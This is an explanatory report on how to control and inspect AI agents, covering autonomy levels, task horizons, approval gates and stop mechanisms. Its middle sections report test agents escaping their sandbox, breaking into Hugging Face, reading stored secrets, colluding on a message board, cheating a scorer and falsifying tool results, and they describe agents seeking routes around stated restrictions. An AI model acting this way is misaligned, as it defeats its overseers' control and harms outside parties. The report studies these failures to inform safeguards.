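# Controllability and Transparency Requirements for AI Agents

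## What separates an AI agent from an assistive tool?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside the conversation, such as tools that send emails, edit files, book travel or move money. An assistive tool is an AI system whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. Most people first used language models as assistive tools, in chatbots that only returned text. Now that companies let these models act, controllability and transparency matter a great deal to the people responsible for the results. Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can direct, limit, pause, stop and correct a running agent in time to affect the outcome. Transparency is the degree to which the people who need to know can find out what an agent is, what it may do, what it did and why.

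When a small firm uses an assistive tool to pay a supplier's invoice, a clerk uploads the invoice and the system drafts a payment instruction with the payee, account number and amount. The clerk compares the draft with the original order, logs in to the bank and enters the payment. An agent connects to the bank with a credential that the firm has issued to it, submits the transfer and files the confirmation. If a fraudster has altered the account number on the invoice, the assistive tool copies the wrong number into a draft, where the clerk has some chance of catching it, but the agent sends the money without the clerk's check.

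*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, makes the same distinction between chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on their output, and agents, which can cause it directly. The drafting system and the paying system may well use the same language model, but they differ in the software around it and the access somebody has granted.

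### Agency as a matter of degree

Researchers have never settled on one definition of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to take in a thermostat. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a boundary at all. They name four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

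- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. "Pay €1,200 to this account on Friday" leaves almost nothing open. "Keep our suppliers paid on time" leaves nearly everything open.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. The drafted instruction has almost none, and the submitted transfer has a lot.
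- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective, such as the lowest possible total of late fees.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which the system's decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions that reach far ahead. A payment agent might hold back one transfer this week so that the account can cover wages the next.

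Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, opens papers, follows up bibliographies and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching and compiling itself. Handing over these tasks saves labour but can also reduce control, since Chan and colleagues note that the user might no longer be able to specify which papers are relevant.

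Some scholars worry about the word "agency", which they regard as a myth that hides the people behind a system and excuses them from responsibility. Chan and colleagues share this worry but argue against ruling out machine agency in advance, because people who do so will fail to notice when they are giving up their own. They make no claim about consciousness. Their model is principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party delegates work to another with different incentives and information. Humans remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring.

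A sliding scale is useful for analysis, but a register or rule needs a cut-off. Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index includes only systems with significant degrees of autonomy, goal complexity, direct interaction with an environment and generality. In practice, a system had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single domain, to keep the survey manageable. It would therefore exclude an agent that only pays invoices, even though such an agent could empty an account.

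### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is a narrower idea than agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. To show that the level of autonomy can change on its own, the paper keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same across its examples. In each one, the user asks the agent to help work out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

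- L1, the user as operator. The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on demand. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries.
- L2, the user as collaborator. Both make plans and both carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. The agent drafts a plan; the user edits it, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis.
- L3, the user as consultant. The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences. It checks with the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the work over directly.
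- L4, the user as approver. The agent turns to the user only for obstacles it cannot clear and for consequential actions. It displays its plan without asking for comments, then stops when it needs a password for a database.
- L5, the user as observer. The agent delivers a finished report, with code and figures. The user can read the activity logs, and has no control except an emergency off-switch.

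L3 and L4 agents differ in what they ask the user. Both work alone for long stretches before asking something, so they can look alike from outside. But an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort companies' internal agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. Other scales are still in use, and they can be confusing because the same term may have different meanings. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the human, while a scale listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, uses it for an AI that gives substantial help but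 only when a human invokes it.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI system. An agent could therefore be at L1, taking every instruction from its operator, with no person involved. Human control depends on the role a person plays, so a system of agents can have a higher level than any agent in it. An agent's level is also a weaker guide to danger than it seems. Feng and colleagues judge the risks to be similar for an L5 agent that can earn revenue by itself and an L4 agent that can do so after one click of approval.

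### Why capability and autonomy come apart

Capability is what a system can do, usually expressed as a benchmark score. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, whereas some scales tie higher autonomy to progress in general ability. A highly capable agent operates at low autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action, and a much weaker one can run unattended if the job is simple and well defined.

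Agency can vary independently of autonomy. Feng and colleagues, who tie agency more closely to an agent's means of acting than Chan and colleagues do, imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day. It has high autonomy but low agency. An agent that has a browser, a code interpreter and a file system but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A firm worried about its payment agent can therefore reduce the agent's agency by removing tools, or reduce its autonomy by requiring more consultation.

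Authority to act also helps separate an agent from an assistive tool. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can have broad credentials. A weak model that can log in to a company's bank account is probably more alarming than a strong one that cannot act.

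An agent's autonomy is not completely separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy by finding the least user involvement with which an agent still passes a set of tasks, so an agent that passes with no help counts as L5. That procedure seems to measure largely capability, and an agent that its developer had deliberately limited to L3 might be hard to place. Autonomy and capability are still distinct, because capability affects which levels are sensible for a given job, while the people who build and deploy the agent choose among those levels.

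### One cycle of a deployed agent

Those people fall into a few roles. The developer builds the model or the agent, and often one company builds the model while another builds the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. The deployer puts the agent to use and sets its permissions. The user makes the request. One person can hold several roles, as when a programmer runs a coding agent on her own laptop.

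The firm in our example has deployed its payment agent at L4, with a rule that any transfer above €5,000 needs a person's consent. An employee types "Pay the invoices due this week." The request goes first to the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, credentials and a loop in which to act. The scaffold assembles the model's text input from the developer's standing instructions, the firm's payment rules, the employee's request, any relevant notes from memory and a description of each available tool.

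The model responds with more text. It can act only by producing text, so its "action" at this point is only a proposal that names a tool, such as one that submits transfers, and gives the details to fill in. The scaffold compares the proposal with the rules. If the amount is above €5,000, the agent halts at an approval gate, where it waits until a person or a rule permits the next action. Otherwise the scaffold attaches the credential and sends the call to the bank. As Zhu and Cai describe such interfaces, the bank's system can authenticate the caller, check that the details are in a valid form, record the request and return a structured result. The scaffold adds that result to the text and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost.

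Partway through, the payment agent may come across a supplier it has no record of. It can then start a sub-agent, another agent that does part of the task, to look up the supplier in a public register and report back. The sub-agent runs through its own cycle, with the payment agent as its "user".

Control over these parts is usually spread out as follows, though contracts and products vary.

| Part | What it does in the cycle | Who usually controls it |
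|---|---|---|
| Model | Proposes the next step | The model's developer |
| Scaffold | Assembles the text, checks proposals, runs the loop | The agent's developer, with settings chosen by the deployer |
| Tools | Connect the agent to the mailbox, the accounts and the bank | The deployer selects them; the outside service decides what they can do |
| Credentials | Prove that the agent may act for the firm | The deployer or the user grants them; the outside service can refuse them |
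| Memory | Carries notes between steps and between jobs | The agent's developer designs it; the deployer or user may be able to read and clear it |
| Sub-agents | Do part of the task | The developer and deployer set limits on them; another company may run them |

No single party controls every row of the table. The firm can cancel the bank credential within minutes but cannot retrain the model, while the model's developer can retrain it but cannot cancel the credential. The supplier waiting for its money controls nothing. Zhu and Cai therefore evaluate the whole arrangement, which they write as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (their word for the scaffold), E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. As evidence that the parts around the model matter, they cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent. Its designers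 built a new set of commands and feedback for the model, and the study argued that such interface choices materially shape what an agent does, even when the model stays the same.

### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of an agent's tasks by how long they take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR runs the model on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve relating the chance of success to human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019,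 perhaps faster since 2024.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR posted the warning in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the record. The figures for the strongest models therefore support an estimate of about two working days of expert labour, possibly more, but not an exact number.

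Cheating also makes a model's horizon difficult to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, appeared on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new evaluations, they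 produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

According to METR, a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can safely run unattended, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times come from people new to the problem. Agents do less well on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed on their own 46% of its research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

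## Why does acting on its own call for more control and transparency?

The argument for tighter control of agents, and for making them easier to inspect, starts from the fact that an agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them. It combines six claims:

- No person stands between the agent's output and its effect.
- Nobody can undo some of the effects.
- Errors compound over many steps.
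- Agents act faster than people can notice and stop them.
- Responsibility spreads over several parties.
- A system that pursues a goal may have reason to keep going when people would want it to stop.

Each claim holds for some agents and fails for others, and a reader can accept one and reject the next.

### From advice to action

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that regulators have tended to picture an AI system as a fixed product that affects the world through a human user. An agent removes that user. For the firm with the payment agent, how much this matters depends on how well its clerk checked the drafts. Suppose fraudsters alter ten invoices a year. A clerk who compares every draft with the original order might catch eight, so two get through. Without her, all ten do. A clerk who approves drafts without reading them catches almost none, so replacing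 her changes very little. The argument therefore depends on people making useful checks, which the limits of human attention give some reason to doubt.

Handing an action over to an AI agent creates a need for transparency as well as control. A clerk who pays a bill on Friday can remember why when her manager asks on Monday. If an agent pays the bill instead, the firm needs an activity log, a time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, permissions used and effects.

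Whether an action can be undone depends on cost and time. A firm can restore deleted files from a backup and may recover a mistaken transfer if it calls the bank quickly, but it cannot take back an email that a customer has read. People also take irreversible actions on a chatbot's advice, but they have a moment to reconsider first. Deployers can restore some of that time, for example by holding the first transfer to every new payee for a day. The argument from irreversibility is much weaker where they do so, which means it depends partly on how people have set up the tools.

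### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, a single wrong step spoils the job, and a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance of completing *n* steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% for 69 steps and 37% for 100. With 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the currency on a batch of invoices will probably get the whole batch wrong. For the same average reliability per step, clustered errors mean that fewer runs fail but each failed run contains more errors. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect. The average reliability per step is still 99%, and 99% of runs succeed, but the one bad run contains a hundred wrong payments.

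Correcting errors changes the result even more. If the agent, or a check in its scaffold, catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But errors can be repaired only while the step can still be undone, so compounding is most dangerous where actions are irreversible.

Some evidence suggests that the simple calculation underestimates how often agents finish long tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. If every hour carried the same independent risk of failure, they would succeed on about 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46 squared), but they succeeded on 35%. The agents may be correcting their own mistakes, or the average may mix jobs that they nearly always finish with jobs that they nearly always fail.

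Some failures do not show up in a per-step figure. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine lost money. A later version, running at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A discount on one sale is an ordinary business decision, so somebody checking sales one at a time could have approved many of them and missed the harmful pattern.

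### How far an agent gets before anyone stops it

If an agent performs 30 actions a minute, and someone notices a problem after 10 minutes and halts the agent 2 minutes later, it will have taken 30 × (10 + 2) = 360 actions. An instant off-switch would have prevented only 60 of them, while noticing the problem in 5 minutes would have prevented 150. If each action has an independent 1 in 200 chance of doing permanent harm, the chance that at least one of the 360 does so is about 84%.

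Checking every action first would bring the number down to zero, but it would also make the agent much less useful. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of a research leader's messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses most of the benefit of delegating, but if she instead reviews the overall pattern at intervals, she may learn of a harm only after it has built up.

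### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

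No person directed the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

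OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence, with METR the source for the date on which Hugging Face cut off access.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through an internal package service | An internal OpenAI team saw signs at about this time, but the leaders who handled the July response did not grasp their significance |
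| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert; staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not connect this activity to an attack until 20 July |
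| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off access on 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July; OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents had regained internet access eleven and a half days before an alert about their activity inside OpenAI's own systems prompted the company to respond. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account.

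Speed was only part of the problem. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. The June alert also shows that people need time to decide what an alert means before they stop anything, a delay the 360-action example leaves out. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and its message board but let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

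OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent taking 30 actions a minute could take 1,800 in that hour. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but METR and Redwood did not examine its safeguards or its response.

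Investigators could reconstruct the incident because several sets of records survived. Hugging Face matched its own platform logs with logs from a sandbox the agents had used. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. METR and Redwood had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

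A small fraction of the activity was missing from the records, and there was so much of it overall that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified records. METR found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently small tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that METR received.

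### Who answers for the result

Many parties contributed to the breach. OpenAI ran the test, and outside researchers had designed it. The package service, made by JFrog, had unknown flaws, as did Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face users had left working credentials on the public internet. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that agents make it worse because each company along the chain knows different things.

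Ordinary software also has long supply chains, and it is not hard to say who launched the agents in this case. The practical difficulty was that no party had both the knowledge and the power to end the attack. Hugging Face could cut off the intruder but did not know whose it was. OpenAI, which could stop the agents, did not know what they were doing. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection three days later, when the same stolen credentials turned up in both investigations.

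Baum and colleagues propose that whoever deploys an agent should be answerable for its conduct even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. This identifies who must explain the agent's conduct, but does not give that person the information needed to explain it.

### A reason to keep going

An agent that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal may have reason to avoid being stopped, since stopping would keep it from reaching that goal. The incident offers evidence of a related tendency to keep working on a task that has no legitimate solution. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

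Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway. The attack gained them nothing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most had already got the correct answer by cheating, and the attack was meant to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's scorer did not make.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so simple self-preservation doesn't explain this behavior. The main model was also atypical, because OpenAI had trained it for persistence and its training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around restrictions. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an agent may resort to unacceptable methods if it has no acceptable way to give up on a task.

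### The case against special requirements

One objection is that permissions and stakes matter more than autonomy. An agent that sorts holiday photos can do little harm even if it runs unattended all year, while an agent with administrator rights over hospital records can do great damage after a single careless instruction. The exposure calculation partly supports this view. If one in 200 of the 360 actions is harmful and each harmful action costs €400, the expected loss is €720. It rises to €36,000 if each harmful action costs €20,000, and it is zero if harmful actions cost nothing, however long the agent runs.

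However, the calculation assumes that an agent's permissions are fixed, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident expanded theirs. OpenAI had given them no direct internet access and no rights at Hugging Face. The link between longer reasoning and joining the message board also suggests that more time adds risk even when the initial permissions stay the same.

Another objection is that ordinary software controls are enough. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI's involvement "doesn't change the fix". It recommends least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), credentials that expire quickly, and monitoring of automated accounts. The incident gives this view considerable support, since many of the test workloads shared one credential and an ordinary monitoring tool raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI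 agrees that the fundamentals remain vital but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. After staff blocked the known route in early July, the agents found another within two days of the rebuilt service coming online, whereas a conventional program would have kept failing at the blocked route.

Oversight can also cost more than it saves. If a clerk costs €30 an hour and spends two minutes on each payment, checking 1,000 payments costs €1,000. If one of them would have been misdirected, at a loss of €400, the checks save at most €400. Checking only the 20 payments above €5,000 costs €20. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to an open-weight model on its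 own computers.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They accept that agents can be useful at lower levels of autonomy, but object to systems that can write and run their own code without limits set in advance, because they think the benefits of full autonomy do not justify the foreseeable harms, especially to safety.

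Mitchell and colleagues' position requires only that people cannot reliably foresee what an unconstrained agent will do and that some of the possible harms are severe, not that every agent is dangerous. Critics can reply that a ban based on autonomy would prohibit harmless systems and allow closely supervised ones with dangerous permissions. "Fully autonomous" also means different things to different people. An L5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale may run without consulting anyone and still be confined to one folder, so it is not necessarily the kind of system Mitchell and colleagues oppose.

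A middle view is that requirements should rise with both an agent's autonomy and the consequences of its actions. The photo sorter might need only a log and an off-switch. The payment agent might pay small bills alone but wait for approval above €5,000, and an agent that could empty the account unattended would need several independent limits or should not run at all. Baum and colleagues describe one way to organise this, in which the deployer first sets rules, limits and conditions for calling a person, then inspects the records after the agent has run and revises the rules. They acknowledge that such a scheme could create an illusion of control.

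This view differs from that of Mitchell and colleagues largely over whether limits set in advance will hold. A deployer can test those limits fairly thoroughly on a weak agent with a few narrow tools. The Hugging Face incident is a strong reason to doubt that they will hold for the most capable agents, although OpenAI was running the agents involved without its usual safeguards. In the company's preliminary experiments, adding the scaffold and instructions from its commercial products cut attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. But even rare failures may still occur when tens of thousands of agents run at once.

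## What does it take to direct, limit and stop a running agent?

To control an agent, people need to set limits in advance and be able to redirect it while it is running. Engineers have studied the second problem for decades in aircraft and factories. In control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. A system is called observable if people can work out its state from its outputs over time.

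### A test from control theory

Consider a cart on a frictionless track. Two numbers describe its state, its position *p* and its speed *v*, and the only input is a push *u* that changes the speed. In each time step:

- new position = *p* + *v*
- new speed = *v* + *u*

In matrix form, the new state is A*x* + B*u*, where *x* is the old state. The matrix A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), describes how the cart moves without a push, and B = (0, 1) describes what a push changes directly. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that a linear system with *n* state variables is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its columns are linearly independent.

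The cart has two state variables, so the columns are B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1), where AB is the effect of the same push one step later. Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. An operator can move it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 10 with a push of +10 followed by a push of −10. If the input could only shift the cart's position, B and AB would both be (1, 0) and the rank would be 1. The operator could then move a moving cart forwards or back but not stop it.

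A matching test checks for observability. The cart passes if a sensor measures its position, since two readings in a row also give its speed, but it fails with only a speedometer, which can't show where on the track the cart is.

Nobody can run these tests on the payment agent, because nobody can write down its A and B. Its state includes the text the model is working from, the notes in its memory and the balance of the firm's account, and the same input can produce different actions on different runs. Kalman's test also assumes that pushes can be any size and that the cart can return to any position, whereas the agent can't unsend an email. The firm needs authorised people to be able to bring the agent from its current state to an acceptable one before much harm is done. They don't need to be able to bring it to every possible state, such as one where the firm's account is empty. They still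 need both parts of Kalman's pair, which here means being able to observe the agent and change what it does.

### States, control points and handovers

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, is based on the same pair. Under it, an AI system is controllable if it can represent its states to a controller and change state by accepting and executing the controller's instructions. The controller can be an authorised person or another external agent, including software, but not the AI system itself.

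A state is a stage of operation. The payment agent might have six: idle, preparing a payment, waiting for approval, submitting, paused and stopped. ISO/IEC recommend that each state make sense for the business, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified people, for example through logs, and be reachable through defined operations. Designers cannot list every state of a system built on deep learning, because they cannot determine all its possible outputs in advance, and the specification counts uncertain states as unsafe.

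A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A system can fail without entering an unsafe state, as in ISO/IEC's example of an AI system that wrongly blocks a loan. It can also cause unwanted consequences while working as designed. For example, a payment agent that pays a forged invoice for €900 may be following its rules exactly. A system is "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has failed. An agent whose scaffold checks for messages only between tool calls is arguably out of control during every long call.

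People apply control at control points, such as a switch or a software function. The span of control is the set of control points needed for a particular purpose. To halt outgoing payments, for example, the firm needs control over the bank credential and the queue of pending transfers, but not over the agent's mailbox.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases those points and another takes them over. Suppose a clerk takes over when the payment agent is halfway through 40 invoices. She has to know which 20 it has paid, and it has to stop submitting payments before she starts. If both can submit payments, even for a minute, they may pay the same invoice twice. ISO/IEC note that both sides of a handover can face uncertainty. The clerk may not know whether the bank accepted the last transfer, and the agent may be unable to reliably verify that a message came from her.

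ISO/IEC define the cost of control as the resources spent, including time and energy, plus any effects on the outside world. A handover should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time and complexity. If the clerk needs 15 minutes to work out what the agent has done, taking over will not prevent a loss that will happen in five minutes.

### Five properties of a controllable agent

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, start from language-model agents in particular. They argue that training a model to behave well makes bad behaviour less likely but does not guarantee that anyone can stop the agent when it does behave badly. They propose five properties, which look like this for the payment agent:

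- Authority: higher-priority control signals override ordinary tasks. If the finance director freezes a supplier's account, an employee's request to pay that supplier fails.
- Interruptibility: a stop takes effect in time, and the agent cannot continue by another route. It must not reply "I have stopped" while a sub-agent submits the transfer.
- Runtime enforceability: the system blocks forbidden actions while the agent is running, whatever the model learned in training.
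- Persistence: a control stays in force over long tasks and many messages. The supplier stays frozen even after the scaffold has shortened the earlier conversation and dropped the message about the freeze.
- Auditability: the system records control decisions so that people can later find out who froze the account, when, and what the agent did next.

Persistence adds the most to the two ISO/IEC conditions, because an agent could meet both by accepting an instruction and changing state as required, then revert an hour later. To secure all five properties, Li and colleagues propose a control layer between the agent and its tools that every tool call must pass through. They present this as a design target and have not built a complete version.

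### From permissions to rollback

The first control is least privilege, which the deployer applies before the agent starts. The firm might issue a bank credential that only allows the agent to pay existing suppliers up to €5,000 each. This limit holds even if nobody is monitoring the agent. Least privilege is harder to apply to open-ended jobs, where the deployer cannot predict what access the agent will need. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read confidential mail and post to a public website can leak the mail.

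Approval gates require a person's approval for actions that the agent sometimes needs to take but should not take alone. If a gate covers only single transfers above €5,000, the agent could bypass it by paying a €6,000 invoice in two halves. Applying the threshold to the daily total for each supplier prevents this. The scaffold must also carry out exactly what the person approved, or an account number could change between the approval and the transfer.

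People may want to redirect the agent while it is running, for instance by telling it to pay only wages today. This relies heavily on the model, which has to interpret the new instruction and drop the old plan. The scaffold can help by clearing old tasks from the queue and narrowing the agent's permissions to match the new job.

A stop ends an agent's run, while a pause suspends it and keeps the agent's memory and unfinished work. A pause gives people time to think, but invoices still fall due and approvals still go out of date while the agent waits.

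Rollback restores an earlier state. It is most reliable inside a database, where software can group changes into a transaction that takes effect completely or not at all. Outside the database, people can usually only compensate for what happened, such as by requesting a refund or sending a correction. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, recommends delaying when some actions become final, much as a firm might hold the first transfer to a new payee. It recommends this only for actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

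### Why an instruction is not enough

A firm could write all these limits into the model's standing instructions, for example "Never pay more than €5,000 without asking," and the model would probably comply most of the time. But Perez points out that an instruction affects only what the model requests, and that a limit in the program that carries out those requests blocks a forbidden action even if the model requests it. If the bank credential has a €5,000 cap, a €9,000 transfer fails regardless of the model's reasoning.

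In tests on ControlBench, a set of high-risk tasks built by Li and colleagues, agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the forbidden goal. Agents can also be too obedient. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges at the command of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A program that checked the stranger's credentials would have rejected the command, regardless of the model's judgment.

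A control outside the model can still fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did in the Hugging Face incident. A coding agent that can edit its scaffold's settings might raise its own limits. Perez therefore requires controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around, which is a much stronger condition than putting them in separate software.

Instructions are still useful, because a program can enforce only what somebody has specified precisely. "Pay nothing above €5,000" is easy to enforce, but "don't pay invoices that look suspicious" requires judgment. The firm can set hard limits on amounts and payees and leave decisions within those limits to the model.

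### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, each with a rough equivalent for an agent.

| Category | For a machine | For the payment agent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | End the program and cancel its bank credential at once | Unfinished payments and lost records |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under power, then cut the power | Accept no new payments, settle the current one, save the records, then cancel the credential | Harm continues during the wind-down |
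| 2 | Bring the machine to rest and leave the power on | Finish the current step and wait, with memory and credential intact | The agent can act again if the hold fails |

An emergency stop on a machine must be category 0 or 1. A saw with an electric brake may stop sooner under category 1, because the brake needs power, which category 0 cuts immediately. The payment agent has a similar problem. If it has scheduled ten transfers for Friday and the firm cancels its only bank credential, the firm may lose its quickest way to cancel the transfers. A second credential that the agent cannot use solves this.

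The right category also depends on why people are stopping the agent. If the agent has made an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a currency, it can help clean up. If an attacker has taken it over, a wind-down gives the attacker more time, so the scaffold or a person should do the cleanup without involving the model.

Perez compares stopping an agent to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a set sequence, and many automatic shutdown systems move to a safe state if they lose power or signal. An agent's credentials can work similarly if they expire every few minutes unless an outside system renews them. A broken connection then stops the agent instead of leaving it to run unsupervised. But shutdown systems can also be attacked. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later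 named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Where a stop takes effect

An agent has no single off-switch, because its parts run in different places. Perez identifies six sites where someone could halt it.

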